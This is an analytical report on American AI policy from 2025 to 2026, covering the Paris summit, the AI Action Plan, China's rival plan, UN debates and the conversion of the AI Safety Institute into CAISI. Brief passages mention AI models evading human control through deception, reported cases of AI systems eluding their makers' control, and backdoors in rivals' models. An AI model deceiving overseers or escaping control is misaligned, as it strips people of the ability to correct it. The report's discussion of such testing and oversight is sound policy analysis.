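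A Biden official could most easily have given the part of the speech about adversaries. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead in chips, and Biden had told agencies to guard American AI against foreign spies. Vance changed the attitude to safety and rules, arguing mainly with the European Union and with Americans who wanted more regulation. The speech is therefore strong evidence that the administration had stopped framing AI policy around safety, but rather weak evidence that it did so because of rivalry with China.

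### The declaration

On the same day France and India, the co-chairs, issued the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without too much concentration in the market
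- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

The signatories made few practical commitments. Nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

Very little of the statement is about safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity". They did not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

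The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did India, Japan and most of Europe. China's signature surprised some observers, Hallam writes, though it is hard to see what Beijing gave up by signing. The text is not binding, leaves out military AI, and gives the United Nations the sort of role in AI governance that China had asked for in Geneva.

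The United States did not sign the summit declaration and declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. An official from a signatory country who had been present for the talks on the text said that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to a Financial Times report reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to a Times report cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Washington had stipulated that the declaration must not mention existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations.

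If the Times was right, Washington got only the first of the three things it wanted. The final text doesn't mention existential risk, but it refers repeatedly to the United Nations and discusses energy and sustainability at some length. Because the text contained so little about safety, the refusal to sign is poor evidence that the United States was rejecting safety. It fits better with a dislike of global governance, which the administration later stated openly. At the next summit, in India in February 2026, the head of the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China's signature was not among the reported objections.

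Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign the declaration, but gave reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Trump's lead, saying "This isn't about the US". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

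Some doubted the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government objected to, while Tasioulas and colleagues thought it wanted to stay aligned with Washington. A person close to the government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", almost the opposite of the official reason. Even so, the complaint about national security was fair, because the text covers only civilian AI and omits weapons and cyberattacks. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

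### Reactions

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen. "AI needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", she said. Macron made the same case in his closing address, which Vance also missed. He argued that people who do not trust AI will refuse to use it, so regulation helps the technology spread. "We need these rules for AI to move forward", he said.

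This was a direct answer to Vance, who assumed that stricter rules meant slower growth. But Macron and von der Leyen weakened it by promising to cut red tape themselves, and von der Leyen announced that a European fund would bring planned investment in AI to €200 billion. Sanger reports that when she met Vance that afternoon, she praised the "optimism" in his speech and did not bring up their differences in front of the press. The list of American participants in that meeting includes diplomats and Vance's staff but nobody from the White House science office, and Vance said they would discuss trade, the economy and security.

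Tasioulas and colleagues suspected that American pressure was already working. They noted that the EU had since abandoned its planned AI Liability Directive, which American businesses had criticised. The timing suggests a link, but Europe also had its own reasons to loosen its rules. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) observed on the day of the speech that the Europeans seemed to be having second thoughts.

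Vance's supporters liked what he said about regulation. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of the European approach, under which a developer may have to show that a product is safe before selling it. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", in which developers go ahead without asking and governments deal with harms as they appear. That approach works well when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is much harder to defend for the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley, because the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed its government's refusal to sign the summit declaration, partly because it would preserve the chance to work closely with American partners.

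Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies the geopolitics of AI, called the speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. That is about right on safety and international agreements, but wrong on chips and China, where Vance promised to continue existing policy. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that after DeepSeek's launch Europeans had briefly thought they could compete in AI. McBride thought Vance had ended that hope by telling them that the Americans were still making the decisions.

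People who worried about safety were unhappy with the summit, and some disliked the declaration as much as Washington did. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Tasioulas and colleagues, however, welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to work, human rights and sustainability.

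Zhang had told the summit that China was "willing to work with other countries to safeguard security" in AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology and sat on the summit's steering committee, found it "stunning" that the discussion of safe and reliable AI had been left to the Chinese (*The new AI world order emerges in Paris*, 2025). Zhang's offer was as general as the declaration, and Chinese officials also used the summit to attack Western limits on access to AI, as they had in Geneva. But the American delegation reportedly had nobody from the AI Safety Institute who could explore the offer with the Chinese experts.

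Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, and he advised against trying to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that work on extreme risks should move to smaller channels run by technical and security experts and limited to the most advanced models. The Trump administration might accept that, because it would not require regulating the whole economy. China, the United States and Britain also have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group, so all three have a reason to keep powerful hacking tools away from such groups. He thought the countries could start cooperating there while still competing, and that a major security incident might persuade them to try.

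## The executive order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the action plan on 23 January 2025, before Vance promised it in Paris. Three days earlier, on his first day in office, he had revoked Biden's Order 14110 through Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's actions. The AI order was item (ggg), the 59th on the list, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That position suggests that Trump was cancelling Biden's orders in general more than judging AI safety. Even so, developers of the largest models no longer had to tell the government about their training plans or red-team test results, and neither Trump's next order nor the action plan restored that requirement.

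Trump left another of Biden's AI orders in force for six months. Biden had signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, less than a week before leaving office. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, when he replaced it with his own order on data centres.

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed in January, is less than two pages long. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order mentions neither China nor the dangers of AI, and the word "safe" occurs only in the cited title of Biden's order. The only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which is a complaint about American developers.

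Trump gave three of his advisers (for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) 180 days to submit a plan for achieving dominance. They also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. Agencies could therefore keep any safety work that they could defend as good for American dominance, and a fair amount survived this way.

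### How the White House prepared the plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the plan, and its adviser Dean Ball did most of the drafting, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The Atlantic Council reported that White House officials said they had drawn on more than ten thousand public comments, especially from American industry. The 180 days ran out on 22 July 2025. The White House published the plan the next day at "Winning the AI Race", a summit in Washington that the Hill and Valley Forum hosted with the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-presents.

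Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who was acting national security adviser as well as secretary of state, signed the 28-page plan. The White House counts more than 90 "recommended policy actions" in it, and the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103. Most have a lead agency, but none has a deadline. The three executive orders that Trump signed the same day have more legal force. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, they cover exporting American AI, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in the federal government.

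### The claim of a race

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by saying that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". (The White House's web page has "security benefits" instead of military ones.) They compared the contest to the space race, which the United States had won. The space race had a clear goal, landing on the Moon, but they did not explain how anyone would know that the AI race was over.

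The introduction to the AI Action Plan predicts that victory will bring new materials, drugs and sources of energy, new kinds of media and education, mathematical breakthroughs, and the reading of ancient scrolls. It sums these up as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Most of these benefits don't depend on coming first, since an American patient can take a drug that a Chinese laboratory discovered. The real case for dominance is military advantage and control of standards, which do depend on who is ahead, but the introduction has only a sentence or two on them.

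The introduction also doesn't name an opponent. Commentators named China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), for example, describes a "race with China". The rest of the plan mentions China by name in three places: a passage on testing Chinese models, a remark that China has built up its electricity grid while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, and a section on international bodies. Elsewhere the White House wrote of "adversaries", "rivals" and "countries of concern". These terms certainly include China, but they leave the plan less explicit about it than its reputation suggests.

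The plan has three "pillars", covering innovation (15 headings), infrastructure (eight), and diplomacy and security (seven). Most of the measures against China are in the third. The plan's first item is "red tape" at home. The White House wanted agencies to repeal rules that slow AI down, to consider a state's AI laws when handing out certain federal funds, and to review Biden-era investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Vance's speech in Paris had a similar balance of topics, though it dealt far less with China.

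### The measures aimed at China

This table lists the relevant actions, based on the full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents.

| Aim | Who leads | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Chinese influence in international bodies | State and Commerce | Argue in diplomatic and standards bodies for rules that favour innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence" |
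| Test Chinese models for propaganda | Commerce, through CAISI | Study Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results "as appropriate" |
| Test rivals' models for security flaws | CAISI, with national security agencies | Look for backdoors, compare the models with American ones, and track how widely people use them |
| Enforce the chip controls | Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council | Explore location checks on advanced chips, and work with intelligence officials to find chips that sellers have diverted |
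| Close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment | Commerce | Write new controls on sub-systems, the components that go into the large machines |
| Bring allies into line | State and Commerce, with Defense and Energy | Get allies to adopt matching export controls and stop supplying adversaries |
| Export the American "stack" | Commerce | Gather proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of chips, models, software and applications, which other agencies then help to sell |
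| Support open-weight models | Commerce, OSTP and the National Science Foundation | Give start-ups and academics better access to computing power, and encourage smaller businesses to use open models |

The Wilson Center found that by mid-2026 agencies had made some progress on most of the plan's recommendations but were still working on tangible results in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reported that several recommendations had become working federal programmes. Progress on the items in the table has been uneven.

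CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models only ten weeks after the plan came out. The White House wrote that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", but the administration agreed that same year to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China.

Of all these measures, the White House has put the most effort into promoting AI exports. The AI Action Plan argued that other countries would buy AI from someone, so failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. Trump signed an executive order to carry out the recommendation the day the plan was released. Companies that the Commerce Department selects get faster export licences, priority for federal credit and diplomatic help abroad.

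Kratsios expanded the programme in a February 2026 speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). To help developing countries pay for American AI, he announced new programmes at four American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and at a new World Bank fund.

He also announced a scheme to include foreign companies' products in American packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers to customers in developing countries. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

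Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) doubted that the money would change much. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they warned that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They wanted the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft.

In June 2026 the government undercut its own effort to sell American AI abroad by imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, after a dispute over the safety of its deployment. Anthropic withdrew the model completely. Officials and the company were still negotiating on 17 June, according to an Axios report retold in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026). Ball, by then a former adviser, told Axios that such an abrupt ban on foreign use showed that policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the exports programme. The ban also gave foreign buyers reason to worry, because it showed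 that Washington could cut off a model they depended on. The episode is also evidence that the administration was not pursuing dominance alone, since it gave up sales and goodwill over a question of safety.

The White House's case for open-weight models was partly about China, though the passage on them does not mention it by name. The White House argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so had "geostrategic value". Its main tool for supporting them was a pilot programme that shares computing power with researchers, which Biden's revoked order had started. The passage contains no warning about what people might do with a dangerous model that anyone can download. In November 2026 two House committees were still recommending a competitive American alternative to Chinese open models, so the goal of setting global standards was some way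 off.

### What survived of the safety agenda

Several subjects from Biden's policy reappear in the plan, usually with a new justification.

Interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does, is the clearest case. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to start a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The White House wanted the programme because the armed forces cannot rely on an unpredictable system "where lives are at stake", whereas a safety researcher might want it for fear that a model will escape human control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also highlighted the military reason in its summary.

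The plan's proposals on evaluations cover reliability and national security. On reliability, NIST would write guidance for agencies that test their own systems, and CAISI would bring testers together at least twice a year. On national security, CAISI would work with developers to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Biden had asked for much the same national security testing in October 2024. The plan added the argument that the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. By that reasoning, safety tests would also help forecast a rival's capabilities.

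Biden's order also listed the danger of models evading human control through deception. The plan's list omits this danger, although the research on control would be relevant to it.

The White House based its biosecurity proposals more directly on preventing harm, and hardly at all on dominance. It argued that because AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, every institution with federal research funding should buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wanted this requirement enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which makes it the toughest safety measure in the plan.

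The AI Action Plan called for incident response measures to limit the damage when AI systems fail. NIST and CAISI would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams, and the government would revise its instructions for handling cyber incidents to cover AI. The aim was to protect critical services at home. The White House did not suggest warning other governments about an incident, an idea Washington and Beijing discussed a year later.

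The White House also dropped other parts of the old agenda. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan mentions the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for Biden's reporting requirement, only as a source of money for manufacturing technology.

In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) thought the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after a year of great advances in cyber and autonomous capabilities. But they found that the White House had departed from the plan when responding to security vulnerabilities, which had unsettled markets.

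### China's plan, three days later

The third pillar, which has "diplomacy" in its title, proposes no talks with China on any subject. Its diplomacy is with allies, whom the White House wanted to recruit as customers and as partners in export controls. Even on biosecurity, where threats can cross borders, the plan calls for working with "allies and partners".

China published its own plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 13-point plan describes AI as an "international public good" and the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing it. The tenth point, on safety, calls for risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing models, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more research on interpretability. Another point proposes that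 countries recognise each other's safety assessments.

Despite their different slogans, both governments wanted interpretability research, testing, emergency planning, open-source models, more electricity and more data. They disagreed about who should write the rules. The White House wanted countries to adopt American technology and, with it, American standards, while China wanted governments to negotiate standards through international bodies.

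China's version sounds more cooperative, but it commits China to very little. It appeals to "all parties" but names no lead agencies, sets no deadlines and does not address military AI. It also serves Chinese interests. Its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would cover American chip controls, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that Beijing uses the UN to weaken American leadership and gain influence. In July 2026 China issued two further plans. One, on international cooperation, covers data, computing power and open-source development, among other areas, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other is on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

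### At the United Nations

Chinese and American officials presented the two approaches at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must stay under human control and warned against an arms race. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the export controls. Kratsios, who spoke next, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the UN transcript. He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endangered progress.

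He conceded that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between countries. His remedy was American law, good statesmanship and the spread of American technology.

The occasion was the next day's launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting with no regulatory power. The General Assembly had approved it by consensus in August, without the United States forcing a vote. According to CSIS, the United States was the only country to push back in September and stayed away from the launch, though Microsoft and Meta took part. In the Security Council debate, however, Russia also objected, on the narrower ground that AI in general was outside the Council's mandate.

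This broke with Trump's first term as well as with Biden. In 2019 the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS also sees a tension with the action plan, in which the White House had proposed to counter Chinese influence inside international bodies. Kratsios seemed to want those bodies to matter less. The plan's section on Chinese influence gives some support to both positions, because two of its three complaints are about burdensome regulation and cultural agendas, and only the third is about Chinese companies.

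That autumn, the United States repeated the message in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

Trump himself made one exception in his September speech to the General Assembly, when he promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment called the declaration unexpected. It was the only point on which Trump asked other countries to join a common effort, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and he gave no details. He did not describe how the United States and China might cooperate, but a treaty on biological weapons would need both countries, and this was the closest he came in the speech to treating a danger as shared.

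### At the summit in New Delhi

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next AI summit, in India in February 2026, and praised Vance for moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" discourages competition, protects large companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He again rejected global governance of AI. He conceded that people will not trust AI without some rules to protect them, and preferred rules for particular uses and industries.

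Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American AI to foreign buyers. He told governments that they could have "sovereign" AI, under their own control and inside their own borders, by building it from American parts. He never named China, but he called America the only AI superpower "willing and able" to give its partners this independence, and he promised models "without embedded political orthodoxies". He also said that American companies recognised "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in competitors' breakthroughs, alluding to the charge of copying. There was little chance of a Chinese reply, since China was "all but absent", TIME reported, because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

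The United States and China then both signed the summit's declaration, though the United States had refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and a slightly later count in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) was 89 in total. The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and economic benefits. They made no concrete commitments but pointed to voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity.

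Brookings (2026) took the signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. This reading is reasonable and fits the earlier suspicion that the Americans objected to the Paris text for reasons other than safety. But signing required no concessions, and the United States and China both signed without reaching any agreement between themselves.

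### Supporters and critics

American businesses were the plan's loudest supporters. The White House collected their praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), where Amazon welcomed consistent standards across the states and the federal government, and the soft drinks lobby also praised the plan. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, liked the clear mission and the attention to AI's benefits, according to the American Presidency Project. Companies that stand to gain from quick permits and help with exports are not neutral judges, so the Atlantic Council's praise for a "thorough and deliberative" process carries more weight. The Council also raised questions about how the government would carry out the plan.

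Foreign critics were more worried about their own countries' place in the plan. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed out how little bargaining power other countries have. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", together with France's own projects, might supply 2 per cent of the world's computing power in 2027, compared with about three-quarters in the United States. The plan supports the complaint in the title, because the White House wanted allies to copy American export controls and proposed using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against those that did not. The rule extends American controls to some goods that other countries make with American technology.

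CSIS worried that the United States was leaving room for China at the UN. No global agreement can achieve much without the country that leads in AI, but China can still use the meetings to win support among developing countries. The administration answers that standards follow from the products people use, so American sales will shape them more than votes in Geneva. China's heavy investment in standards bodies has had mixed results, which gives that answer some support.

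The administration's oversight of AI at home later drew criticism. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) described a report which found that the government increasingly depended on private firms to assess and control powerful systems. The action plan had made this dependence likely, because it gave the testing of frontier models to CAISI "in partnership with" their developers and proposed no way to make a developer take part. In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord with the industry and an order on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

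## How the AI Safety Institute was renamed and redirected

CAISI had had its new name for only seven weeks when the White House assigned it much of the AI Action Plan's testing work in July 2025. For the first months of Trump's term it was still Biden's AI Safety Institute (AISI), and it was not clear that it would survive.

### January to June 2025

Congress had never made AISI permanent. Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were asking lawmakers to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI left the institute in place but with little protection.

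NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, stepped down at the start of the year to run a standards organisation. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, shortly before the Paris summit, which her staff did not attend.

On 19 February, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The cuts were part of a government-wide drive by Elon Musk's "efficiency" team, DOGE, to fire employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year. AISI was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

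Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) could not establish whether the administration was targeting AISI's staff for their work or because they were easy to fire. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same cuts threatened more than half of the people running the government's subsidies for American chip factories, and an administration trying to beat China had good reason to keep them.

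Many of the institute's defenders appealed to the administration's own goals. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens said that eliminating AISI would not make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy made the older argument that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, though he too mentioned the harm to national security.

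By April, Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to affect government scientists, including the institute's researchers, and their outside partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025). This raised doubts about how NIST would choose what to study and how to evaluate it.

By late May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided to keep the institute in some form. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said that companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft press release in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities,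 including international work.

Lutnick announced a different name on 3 June. If Axios's sources were right, the administration had been willing to keep the word "safety" until shortly before then, so dropping it may have been a late choice about presentation.

### The old and new duties

The old duties in the table below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2023 announcement of AISI and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The new ones come from the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

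| Task | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Work with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and joint research, under voluntary agreements | Kept |
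| Dangerous abilities | Tests for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons | Tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept |
| Models acting on their own | Tests for harmful autonomous behaviour | No mention | Dropped from the list |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing where content came from | No mention | Dropped from the list |
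| Rivals' abilities | No specific task | Assess American and "adversary" systems, the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Added |
| Rivals' hidden flaws | No specific task | Look for "malign foreign influence" and backdoors (hidden functions that an attacker can trigger) | Added |
| Foreign governments | Work with similar institutes in allied and partner countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Replaced |
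| International standards | Develop shared approaches to safety | Ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" | Replaced |

Lutnick kept most of AISI's work with American companies. The description of CAISI as industry's main contact in the government closely followed Biden's memorandum.

Lutnick's most important omission was the testing of models that act on their own. He introduced his list of risks with "such as", so CAISI could still study the subject, but he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. In 2025 cyberattacks probably fit that description better than loss of human control did. By September 2026 loss of control had become one of the most visible risks. There had been alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and Trump was asking companies to police themselves more strictly.

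Lutnick gave the institute a role in both kinds of contest that run through the administration's AI policy. The work on "adversary" systems is aimed largely at China, although the statement, like Trump's January order, does not name it. The instruction about burdensome foreign regulation gave a testing laboratory a part in trade diplomacy, and it fits Europe much better than China, since Vance had complained in Paris about European laws.

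### Lutnick's explanation

Explaining the change, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, and said CAISI would make sure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece published the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

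The sentences may be consistent if Lutnick was rejecting compulsory rules while supporting voluntary tests. He had told the Senate in January that he wanted light-touch standards, and his remarks on 27 May drew the same distinction. On this reading, a developer can ask CAISI whether its model helps people make weapons and then decide for itself how to respond.

But Lutnick's complaint didn't fit AISI, which could not regulate or censor anybody. Its agreements were voluntary, and the compulsory reporting requirement in Biden's order had ended in January. Lutnick was also promising more than voluntary testing can deliver, because a tester without legal powers can't ensure that a product meets any standard.

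A year later, in a dispute with Anthropic, Lutnick's Commerce Department did limit an innovator on security grounds, by placing export controls on the company's newest models. It lifted them by the end of June 2026, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reports. The department imposed the controls using a legal power that CAISI does not have.

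### Agreements with AI companies

AISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST. Kelly said at the time that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", justifying the institute's work by its benefits for innovation, as Lutnick later did.

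CAISI extended this system to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Musk's xAI had stayed out when other large developers signed up to help AISI with its guidelines and standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agency renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

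The companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version might refuse to answer a question about making a pathogen, so a tester would learn very little about the model's abilities. Without the refusals, CAISI can measure those abilities and estimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a joint task force.

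By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, although Lutnick's statement had mentioned only unclassified ones. The institute's technical work thus went beyond what its 2025 mandate described. NIST said the agreements would help the government understand AI's capabilities and "the state of international AI competition," so testing American models had also become a way to track that competition.

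CAISI gained a larger role in 2026, but no power to compel anyone. Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September. CAISI has a part in that framework. Without the text, outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to do or what would happen if a model did badly.

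The White House left CAISI out of other work that seemed to suit it. In July the White House started "Gold Eagle", a programme for coordinating responses to computer security flaws. The Commerce Department as a whole took part, but the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, Сизов reports, citing CNBC.

### Money, staff and control

The institute's budget makes it look less important. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that calls the American one "tiny" and mentions departures. The United States has far more frontier developers to test than Britain does. OpenAI and others asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

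Its leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 Commerce hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Сизов writes that, according to sources who spoke to The Washington Post, officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months without giving a public reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head.

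The White House meanwhile took more control of the institute. Around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

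The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the arrangement hope it will bring the institute prominence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to please technology companies. The institute had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The planned move can't have caused the halt, which came first, but the halt makes the critics' fear more plausible. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the tests are finding fewer problems or officials are withholding the results.

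### The international network

AISI had also been the American member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. The network's ten members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

Lutnick did not mention the network in June 2025. *Shaping AI standards to protect America's most vulnerable tech innovators*, published in Tech Policy Press, doubted the network's future because his instructions to resist foreign regulation and dominate international standards suggested that CAISI was interested in "capture" rather than collaboration. It conceded that it would be naive to think AISI had never served American dominance.

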